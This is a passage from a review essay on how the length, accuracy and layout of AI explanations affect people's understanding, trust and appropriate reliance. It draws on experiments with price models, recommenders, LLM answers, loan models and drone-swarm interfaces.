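Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that the weights caused information overload, drawing people's attention away from the apartment so that they did not notice its odd combination of rooms. They also consider anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who could see the weights were good at guessing the price the model would predict, so when that price was too high, their own guess was high too. That guess was still on the screen when they made their final estimate.

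The third experiment fits both accounts. Estimating prices first made people look closely at each apartment before any weights could distract them, and it gave them their own estimate as an anchor. The fourth experiment separated the two accounts. People had no guess at the model's price to act as an anchor, yet seeing the weights still made them correct the price less. The difference between the groups disappeared when a red message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

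The message's effect is good evidence that people with the visible model had not given the odd combination enough weight, but weaker evidence that they had too much to read. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has very few numbers, and in the earlier experiments the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake. Visible weights might instead make a price look justified, because the reader can see how it adds up. A message that tells people to think again would counteract that too. The experiments did not measure where people looked or how hard they were working, so they can't show which explanation is right.

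Overload better explains the trouble people had with the eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights were worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared in both experiments.

A later test found no general harm from seeing the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast bike demand with either a visible or a hidden model. The average error was 109 with the visible model and 116 with the hidden one, a small difference given how widely people varied within each group. These averages could hide a few serious mistakes that people failed to catch.

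Short texts can also demand attention. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used eye-tracking to study notices telling newspaper readers that AI had helped produce an article. One-line notices led to longer fixations and more eye movements than detailed ones, and readers reported about the same workload for both. Interviews suggested that the one-line notices left people wondering what the AI had done. These notices are much simpler than explanations of decisions, but the drone's "checking on a person" could raise similar questions.

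The written reasoning of language models seems more likely to overload readers. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had looked for errors in such reasoning complained that it was long, repetitive and badly organised. When the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier step, they couldn't connect its premises to its conclusions. Some gave up following the argument and checked individual claims in a web browser.

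Better organisation can help readers understand an AI system's reasoning without removing any of it. *ReTrace* (2025) divides the reasoning into numbered steps and labelled phases with short summaries, and readers can open any step to see the original text. Readers understood the reasoning better in this format than as raw text, and felt that it took less effort.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) found something similar for explanations of the data behind a property recommender. Its 32 participants read either a summary or a detailed account, then wrote critiques of the system. The detailed account consistently led to better critiques when people saw it in stages, but not when they saw it all at once. This result is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the report gives no effect sizes. Still, it fits with the experience of people who read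 language models' reasoning and found it difficult partly because of the order and layout of the material.

### Covering more of the system, or describing it more exactly

The apartment experiments varied how much of the model people saw, but everything they saw was accurate. The music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues varied accuracy as well. Its 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs that a program had chosen for them. The program found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their collections, and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. Participants had paper explanations in one of four versions:

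| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Explanation of the rest of the program | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the actual trees | Overview of the whole process, the program's confidence and 15 similar listeners | Three of the four highest scores |
| Complete but less sound | Rule based on one feature, such as loudness | The same | Second-highest average |
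| Medium on both | One simplified tree | Confidence and 10 similar listeners | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sound but less complete | Sample of the actual trees | Five similar listeners | Among the lowest scores |

Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements from their correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The people given the most to read generally understood the most, although the best score was only 8.4. The researchers had expected the sound and complete version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best.

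Some of the additional information was much more useful than the rest. Half the people who referred to the overview described the recommendation process correctly, a higher proportion than for any other part of the explanation. Participants mentioned the confidence figures only twice in the study. The actual decision trees caused the most trouble. People given them expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, and looked at the overview less than people given the one-feature rule. An exact account of one step can apparently distract readers from how the whole system works.

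Complete explanations also failed to correct some false beliefs. Every participant had a sheet listing all the information the program used, yet each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

With four or five people per version and no statistical tests, these results could easily be due to differences between individuals. The scoring may also favour the longer explanations, since someone who has read about more parts of a program can make more correct statements about it.

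Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested the same two properties on specialists. They showed 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles three videos of missions, in which an operator asked questions such as why the vehicle was spiralling up. Seven people saw each version of the replies. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the explanations had increased their understanding:

| Reply | How the vehicle works | What it was doing |
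|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 |

The brief reasons scored significantly higher than the other two versions. Each reason also had a confidence label of high (above 80%), medium or low (below 40%). Every group saw these labels, so the study can't show whether they helped or how precise they should be.

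The study by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggests a problem with giving only an uncertain system's best guess. In one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. The system seemed inconsistent to people who saw one reason at a time, while the others had already seen the alternative. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think this may explain some of the low ratings. Even so, the one-reason group's ratings for understanding how the vehicle works rose with each video and ended up the highest of the three groups, so brief lists may have less of an advantage on longer missions.

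Both studies found that explaining one thing in detail was a poor substitute for wider coverage, but they measured coverage differently. Kulesza and colleagues considered an explanation more complete if it described more parts of the program, while Chiyah Garcia and colleagues considered it more complete if it gave more possible reasons for one manoeuvre. Giving more possible reasons is useful when the system has not yet identified the real one, but the second study's result does not show that an explanation should list every cause of a decision when the causes are known.

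The studies disagree about detail less than their shared terms suggest. The music listeners did best with the most detailed version, while the specialists preferred brief reasons, but Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the specialists already knew most of the details. Before watching the videos, the specialists had rated their understanding of underwater vehicles above 6 out of 7. The brief replies were also still true, whereas a rule that mentions only loudness misdescribes a program that uses 100 trees.

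Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested much more directly what happens when an explanation is inaccurate. Their 200 participants saw line charts and predicted whether an imaginary AI would put each one in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find. A coloured highlight was supposed to show where it was. For some people the highlight covered the right stretch exactly, while for others it was shifted to one side. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it:

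| Overlap between the highlight and the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly as overlap dropped from 85% to 70% and hardly changed below that, while the difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Individual results varied widely around these averages. With a perfect highlight, some people predicted very well and others were close to guessing. At 70% overlap or below, nobody got more than 75% right.

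These people had only the highlight, whereas the listeners with the one-feature rule could also read an overview of the program. That may be why an inaccurate explanation did so much more damage here. A shifted highlight also misses part of the right stretch, so it is less complete as well as less sound. Even so, the result is a reason not to shorten an explanation by making it less accurate, at least if the reader has no other way to learn how the system works.

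### Why people's own ratings are a poor guide

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them. Baer and colleagues did both, and found that people's ratings of the explanation were related to how accurately they predicted the AI only when the highlight was perfect. When the highlight was inaccurate, which is when a designer would most need the ratings to be informative, people who rated the explanation well were no better at predicting the AI.

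An explanation can lower people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people used forecasting software with or without an explanation of its statistical model, and those who received no explanation reported the highest understanding. This may be partly because they had less to understand, without a statistical model to make sense of. The specialists in the underwater study instead rated how much the explanations had helped them, but those ratings still can't show whether they would predict the vehicle's next move correctly.

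Ratings of how easy an explanation is to use are more informative, but they mainly measure effort. Lage and colleagues found that the ratings closely followed response time, though they warn that people paid a fixed fee per task have a reason to like anything that lets them finish sooner. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people found summaries more comfortable to read, but their critiques were no better.

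Prediction tests can also miss misunderstandings. Even with a perfect highlight, only 14 of the 51 people in the study by Baer and colleagues correctly described the pattern the AI used, and 31 described a wrong one. Some of those 31 had still predicted its decisions accurately. They may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, or they may have relied on something that usually appeared with it. A prediction test on ordinary cases can't distinguish between these two possibilities. An operator who believes that the drone descends only for people would predict every descent correctly in clear weather, and would first be wrong on a day with mist and low contrast.

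## How the amount of detail affects trust and reliance

An operator who understands why the drone descended still has to decide whether to let it continue. Extra detail might help the operator decide well, or it might just make them more likely to approve. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by asking people only how much they trust the system.

### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

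Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, or how likely its answer is to be right. They measure reliance by what people do, such as how often they accept the system's advice. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice was right, so researchers can measure it only if they know the correct answers and include cases where the system is wrong.

Suppose the drone reports 100 possible walkers over a season, of which 80 are people and 20 are sheep. Two operators each confirm 90 of the reports:

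| | People confirmed | Sheep confirmed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Second operator | 72 | 18 | 74 |

Both operators follow the drone's advice equally often and might rate their trust in it the same. But the second operator confirms nine in ten people and nine in ten sheep, so their decisions don't depend on whether the drone is right. This operator would do better to confirm everything, which would give 80 correct decisions.

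Trust and acceptance can also differ. An operator who has little trust in the detector may still let the drone descend, because a wasted descent does less harm than failing to spot a walker.

### How detail could raise or lower each one

If the designers expand "there is a person and confidence is high" into a paragraph about the detector, its threshold, the light and the shape it found, the operator may take the paragraph's length as a sign that the drone is competent. This is often a reasonable way to judge people, since someone who can give many reasons usually knows the subject. But software can produce such a paragraph just as easily when it has mistaken a sheep for a person. If length alone persuades the operator, they will trust and accept more reports, whether right or wrong, including more sheep mistaken for people.

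The paragraph might instead reveal a weakness, such as a detector that responds to any warm shape of about the right size, and trust should then fall. An operator who responds by checking small warm shapes more carefully will rely on the drone more appropriately, but one who decides the drone is useless will start rejecting correct detections of walkers.

Some details help the operator check a report. If an explanation mentions a red jacket, for example, a glance at the picture may be enough. But long explanations are tiring, and an operator who stops reading them may accept every report or ignore them all, regardless of what the explanations say.

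These effects can all occur at once, so an experiment's average result shows only which one was strongest for those readers and that system.

### Longer answers and higher confidence

The best evidence that people treat length as a sign of quality comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the study, 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

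In the main test of length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. The middle length had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the longest had 64 to 115. The model produced each answer before any of its explanations, and every question appeared at all three lengths, so the answers were equally accurate at each length.

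People's confidence rose with each increase in the length of the explanation, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.57 with the shortest explanations and 0.54 with the longest. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did.

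This result reflects the amount of detail, because the researchers varied the model's expressions of confidence separately. The longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, but people had little means of checking those reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A specialist who could spot a bad reason might respond to length differently.

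A few words about uncertainty helped people judge a model's answers more than a hundred words of reasons did. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed existing responses rather than testing new people, and kept only the responses to explanations whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's ratings tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers were no more accurate.

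Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for a best length. They asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven answers, the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion and left the reasoning before it alone. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct judgment, with 95% confidence intervals:

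| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| GPT-5's answer was right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People usually accepted wrong answers that were short or long, so they did worse than guessing on them. The advantage of medium length is much less certain. There were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, so one unusually obvious mistake could account for most of the difference. The researchers also did not write the same answer at three lengths. Some people commented that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, which may have been easier to see in some answers than in others for reasons unrelated to length.

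Extra text can also raise trust by making a difficult chart easier to understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining AI decisions in seven scenarios, with and without a written explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol produced from the chart. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Both rose in all seven scenarios, and the gains were largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

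The text changed both the amount of information and its form, since it added words and translated a picture into sentences. Truss and colleagues found that much of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding, but they did not test whether people actually understood the charts better. They also recorded time on the page and how helpful people found the text, but none of their measures shows whether people would reject a wrong decision. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites research on clinical decision support in which fuller explanations raised both trust and over-reliance.

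### Trust after a disappointing grade

More information does not always raise trust, even when the procedure it describes is fair. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with a university class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which satisfied the students until they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

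Kizilcec tested this pattern in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. The 103 learners also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Each then received a final grade with one of three amounts of information. The first group read one sentence giving the grade. The second read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. The third also saw their peers' original grades and how the procedure had adjusted them.

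Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| Information | Grade more than two points below expectation | Grade close to expectation or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
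| Grade, procedure and original peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In the first and third groups, disappointed learners trusted the system less than the other learners did, but in the second group they did not. Kizilcec concludes that some information restored their trust and more information removed it again. The averages fit that conclusion, but the gap narrowed in the second group partly because the other learners' trust was 0.48 points lower than in the first. The significance tests also compared disappointed learners with satisfied ones in the same group, not with disappointed learners who had received different amounts of information.

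The third group received more information, and also a different kind. The explanation of the procedure described how the system treated everyone, while the original grades showed how peers had judged the learner's own work. A learner who saw that the procedure had reduced a peer's high mark had a new reason to complain. Kizilcec suggests that the additional grades may have drawn attention back to the disappointing result or confused people, and learners in the third group did rate their understanding lower than those in the second.

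The experiment measured only learners' opinions, so it can't show which group's level of trust was most justified. Kizilcec cites earlier work in which similar adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate, so the disappointed learners may well have been too suspicious. But a persuasive description of an inaccurate procedure might have reassured them just as much.

### When understanding should lower trust

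If a system has a serious fault, a good explanation should make people trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this by showing 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, charts that explained a model's loan recommendations. The researchers had trained the model on census data that favoured men, and in one test it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Two of the applicants shown were identical except for their sex, and the model approved only one.

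In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six existing types of chart. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The connection ran mostly through perceived bias. Each additional point on the comprehension test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the effect of comprehension on trust by this route:

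*0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63*

Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. They then changed one thing at a time in three experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to a chart that had left readers to estimate them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
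| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Showing a more complex chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are what a designer should want. Exact values helped people notice the bias, and they trusted the biased model less. Trust rose when the model became fairer. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that showing exact values had failed.

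In the third experiment, the more complex version let readers open additional charts showing how each feature affected the recommendation. The model was just as biased as in the simpler version, and people understood it almost as well, but they noticed the bias less and trusted the model more. The fuller display had lowered trust in the first experiment. The effect on trust depended on whether the extra material made the model's fault easier or harder to see.

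People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one. This effect was 1.26 standard deviations, about three times the effect of making the model fairer. Some people saw discrimination just because the list of features included sex and age, even when the fairer model made the recommendations. Kaufman and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, so the results do not show whether people would overrule a biased recommendation.

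The lower trust that followed full explanations in Winikoff's trial had no such benefit, because those systems made no mistakes.

### Layout, fluency and tone

Explanations with similar content can affect readers differently depending on their presentation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's written reasoning. Their 50 participants looked for errors in solutions to arithmetic, logic or factual research problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, and the rest were correct.

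| Format | Chosen as favourite | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct solutions | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain sequence of steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Steps, with a score for agreement between several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, followed by steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
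| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| General template, then applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Plain steps gave the best results for finding errors and avoiding false alarms. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's favourite format was a different one, the plan, but it beat plain steps by only two votes. There is better evidence of a mismatch between opinion and performance in which format people thought would help them evaluate reasoning critically, where sixteen chose the series of smaller problems and only six chose plain steps. People located errors almost as well in the smaller problems as in plain steps, but they also raised the most false alarms there, and an operator who did the same would reject a good deal of sound advice.

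These percentages are rough. Each person checked one problem in all six formats, so there were at most 50 judgments per format, divided between correct and faulty solutions. The difference in false alarms between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three people. Lim and colleagues also let the length and level of detail vary with the format, so their results are mainly about form and can't show how much reasoning to display. Written reasoning is also not a reliable record of a model's computation, so an error in it shows that the argument is bad, but not necessarily how the model reached its answer.

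Fluent writing can make errors harder to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed two language models through training and used other AI models to judge whether their answers were correct. Judges sometimes accepted a wrong answer when they saw no explanation. For one of the language models, on school arithmetic, reading the explanation led the judge to correct this mistake 72% of the time before a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and 60% of the time afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed clues to the errors.

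Rewriting explanations in a different style did not help the judges either. The judges did better when the explanations included outside information, such as the results of a fact check. Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, which may miss different clues than people do.

A chatbot's tone can also affect reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people had to choose between conflicting sources, and they agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. Warmth adds no facts or reasons, so the amount of detail does not explain this result.

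### When checking costs less than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is too pessimistic to conclude from these findings that explanations mostly persuade people and that longer or smoother ones persuade them more. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, an explanation of an answer to a reading question took about as much effort to read as the passage. People had little reason to use such explanations, so the explanations made little difference.

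In a simplified version of this account, *t* is the effort of doing the task alone, *v* is the effort of checking the AI's answer with the help of the explanation, *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. If a check always reveals a mistake, checking is the best choice when:

*v < t and v < p × L*

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right four times in five. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit it had chosen. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

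The first study varied *t* by changing the size of the maze. The highlighted path clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone, but not in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares.

The second study varied *v* by showing some people the path as a highlight and others the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions, which did no better than an answer without any explanation. Both explanations contained the same information in the same amount of detail, so the difference between them was an effect of form.

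A third, exploratory study made mistakes easier to see. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Another version showed the path only up to the wall. It did better than the written directions, and there was no clear difference between it and the full path. Designers can therefore sometimes remove detail without making people less careful, as long as the evidence of a mistake remains.

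The fourth study varied the reward for a correct answer, which changed *L*. If the AI is wrong one time in five, someone who accepts every answer loses an average of 0.2 cents per maze when a correct answer earns one cent, and 10 cents when it earns 50. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand, and when the mazes were harder.

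Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone who looks can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, agree that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, but argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, the model's weights showed how it calculated a price, but a reader could check the arithmetic and still not know whether the price was realistic.

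A small test by Zhu and colleagues also fits the account. They asked 19 students to judge whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation, a difference of about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition. The explanations apparently added little because the students could work out enough for themselves. AI judges that had to respond without working through the problem improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the explanation.

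In *The Decision to Verify*, some people who trusted chatbots accepted answers without checking them, although they had fact-checking tools available. Others checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. This may be partly because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and someone who thinks an answer is almost certainly right will see little benefit. Anything that makes people trust an answer too much, including unnecessary length, can therefore keep them from checking it properly even when checking is easy.

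How much people rely on an AI system may also depend on what others around them do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which users copied one another's habits. Making checks easier did not reduce the harm from over-reliance, because users still followed others who didn't check. Making checks visible to everyone led almost all users to start checking. No real people took part, so the simulation shows only that a group could behave this way, but copying colleagues who don't check is a plausible risk in a rescue team whose members see each other confirm every report within seconds.

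The drone's operator can already check the detection easily by looking at the picture. A box around the warm shape in frame 8841 would let the operator see at a glance that it was a sheep, even though the box would add no reasons to the explanation. Adding the detector's score of 0.94 and its threshold of 0.80 would make the explanation longer and more exact but wouldn't help the operator find the sheep in the picture.

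## Explanations when time is short

The drone's operator can recognise a sheep by glancing at the picture, but only if there is time. Most of the experiments on understanding and reliance let people work at their own pace, but someone who supervises several drones, or a car in traffic, has to finish reading while they can still change the outcome. Experiments have found that extra detail can use up that time, but can also save time by reducing the operator's work.

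### A time budget

Some explanations take much longer to produce than others. Tracing an alert through the phone network's graph is almost instant, but a trained reader can take an hour or two to interpret an attribution graph of a language model, which is too long to help with a live decision.

The operator then has to read the explanation and check it. As an illustration, suppose that the operator reads 240 words a minute and needs five seconds to find the right picture and look at it. A descent takes 20 seconds. Two drones start descending at the same moment, and the operator deals with one after the other:

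| Explanation | Words | Reading one | Reading two | Reading and checking two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph on the detector, the light and the shape it found | 60 | 15 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| All conditions checked | 13 | 3.25 s | 6.5 s | 16.5 s |
| Deciding conditions | 8 | 2 s | 4 s | 14 s |
| One phrase | 4 | 1 s | 2 s | 12 s |

The operator spends 30 seconds reading the paragraphs before any checking, and both descents end before that reading is done. The list of conditions fits into the 20 seconds. Cutting the list from 13 words to four saves only four and a half seconds over the two alerts, because checking now takes most of the time. The designers would then gain more by putting the picture beside the alert than by removing words.

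The deadline for an explanation depends on how long the operator can still change the outcome. A drone that has descended over a sheep can climb again, so a late explanation wastes a little battery and a few minutes of searching. If a car has not recognised a cyclist, the explanation has to arrive while the operator can still prevent a collision.

Other events also take up the operator's attention. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, a simulation study, participants found three drones fairly manageable but had more trouble with more than six. They had to monitor each drone's condition, analyse its sensor data and keep track of how the drones affected one another. Tracking these interactions gets harder faster than the fleet grows, since three drones make three pairs and six make 15. An explanation that suits an operator with one drone may therefore be far too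 long for an operator with six.

### Two alerts at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this problem with DroneResponse, a search-and-rescue system much like the imaginary drone's. Its screen shows several drones on a map, with their video streams down one side. An explanation appears whenever a drone changes its behaviour, so the operator does not have to ask for one.

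Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of an early drone interface, which put the explanation in a large box, to 26 students taking a course on drone software. Of these students, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. In the redesigned version, a small label beside the drone on the map showed the event, such as mist, and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower. The large box appeared only when the drone's confidence fell below a threshold. It contained video frames showing the evidence, as well as details such as changes in speed and altitude.

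The main study used five recordings of about 90 seconds each. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang analysed the answers of 78 crowd workers with no experience of flying drones, each of whom watched one recording in the role of an emergency responder. Seven experts, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. The researchers froze each video after an explanation had appeared, then asked people to describe what was happening and to answer multiple-choice questions. The table gives the crowd workers' results:

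| Events in the recording | Explanation | Mission details correct | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of a person | One alert | 23% | 66.0 |
| Real mist | One alert | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| False report of mist and a real person | Two alerts, minimal | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| False report of mist and a real person | Two alerts, detailed | 32% | 84.5 |
| Mechanical failure and a change of route, both real | Two alerts | 49% | 74.0 |

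In the two recordings with mist and a person, 64% of crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses when given minimal explanations, compared with 48% when given detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations of several drones reduce operators' awareness, and recommend showing only the information needed for an immediate decision.

The difference could easily be chance. Each recording averaged about 16 viewers, so 16 percentage points is two or three people, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 25% of those who saw the detailed version noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking the person, yet 48% had supposedly understood two responses, including that switch.

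Besides being longer, the detailed version added pictures, flight data and another place to look. Some people checked the pictures in the box instead of the live video, which may have saved them time. With minimal explanations, 88% were fully aware of the person, while with detailed ones, 87% were aware of the mist. If that pattern is real, the extra material drew people's attention towards the mist, which was the less important event and also the false one.

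The number of alerts seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail. Median workload was almost the same for the minimal and detailed versions, and higher than for any other recording. With one event, more than 80% of crowd workers looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to, but with two, only about 20% looked at the video from both drones. People who ran short of time apparently skipped the video check that would have exposed the false report of mist.

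Experts did not reliably catch mistakes either. Five of the seven accepted the false report of a person, even though it was the only event in that recording. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take this as evidence that explanations worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions while ignoring evidence against them. But every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without one. The experts may have been wrong because the video was hard to make out. Of the 15 comments by crowd workers about objects being hard to recognise, ten concerned this recording.

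Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also propose a limit of four pieces of information, because people correctly reported an average of four details whatever they watched. That average depends partly on which questions the researchers asked, so it is a rough guide at best.

The rule for when to show the large box has a weakness that testing more participants would not fix. The operator gets pictures and details when a drone is unsure but only a label when it is confident, and so has the least evidence for catching a confident mistake. The false report of mist in the minimal version was one such mistake.

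### When more information helped

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have more often found that operators do better with fuller displays. They use "transparency" for the amount a display reveals about an automated system. Many of them follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, explains its three levels. Applied to the imaginary drone, they might look like this:

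| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and intends to do | "Descending for a closer look." |
| 2 | Why | "There is a person and confidence is high." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain that is | "In position in 20 seconds. One report in five is a sheep." |

The levels correspond to three parts of situation awareness: noticing what is there, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. Bhaskara notes that, according to Chen and colleagues, an operator may need only the action and its expected outcome when time is short, which would mean leaving out the reasons.

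Yet reasons made the most difference in the best-known experiment on the model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to send uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. In three of every eight, outside information such as the commander's intent made the agent's main recommendation wrong.

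The basic display showed only the plans. The next display added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed. According to Bhaskara, showing reasons raised the rate at which people correctly accepted the agent's advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Also showing uncertainty brought it to 89%, which was not a reliable improvement. Mercado and colleagues found that overall performance and trust rose with the amount of information, while workload and response time did not.

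More detail did not always help in the other early experiments that Bhaskara reviews. In one, an agent advised a convoy to change its route because of dense fog. Performance got worse when the display also gave the time of the fog report. The extra words were few and quick to read, but people seem to have been unsure what to make of the time, and the display didn't explain it.

Fuller displays can also speed people up. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes experiments in which operators responded faster to system faults, and others in which they started evasive manoeuvres sooner. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises several reviews and meta-analyses, and reports that more information can make people's use of automation more accurate without taking more time or effort.

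### Twelve seconds to decide

Few of these experiments varied how much time people had. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation from a program about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

When people had 13 fewer seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A fuller display made them more accurate and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

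*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of task in more detail. Participants choose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. These factors carry different weights in the decision, and conditions along the route, such as rain, change the scores. A program called the Recommender suggests one vehicle and is right 80% of the time. The basic display shows the weights. The fuller one also shows which vehicle the Recommender judged better on each factor and includes a bar chart of how the Recommender adjusted the scores.

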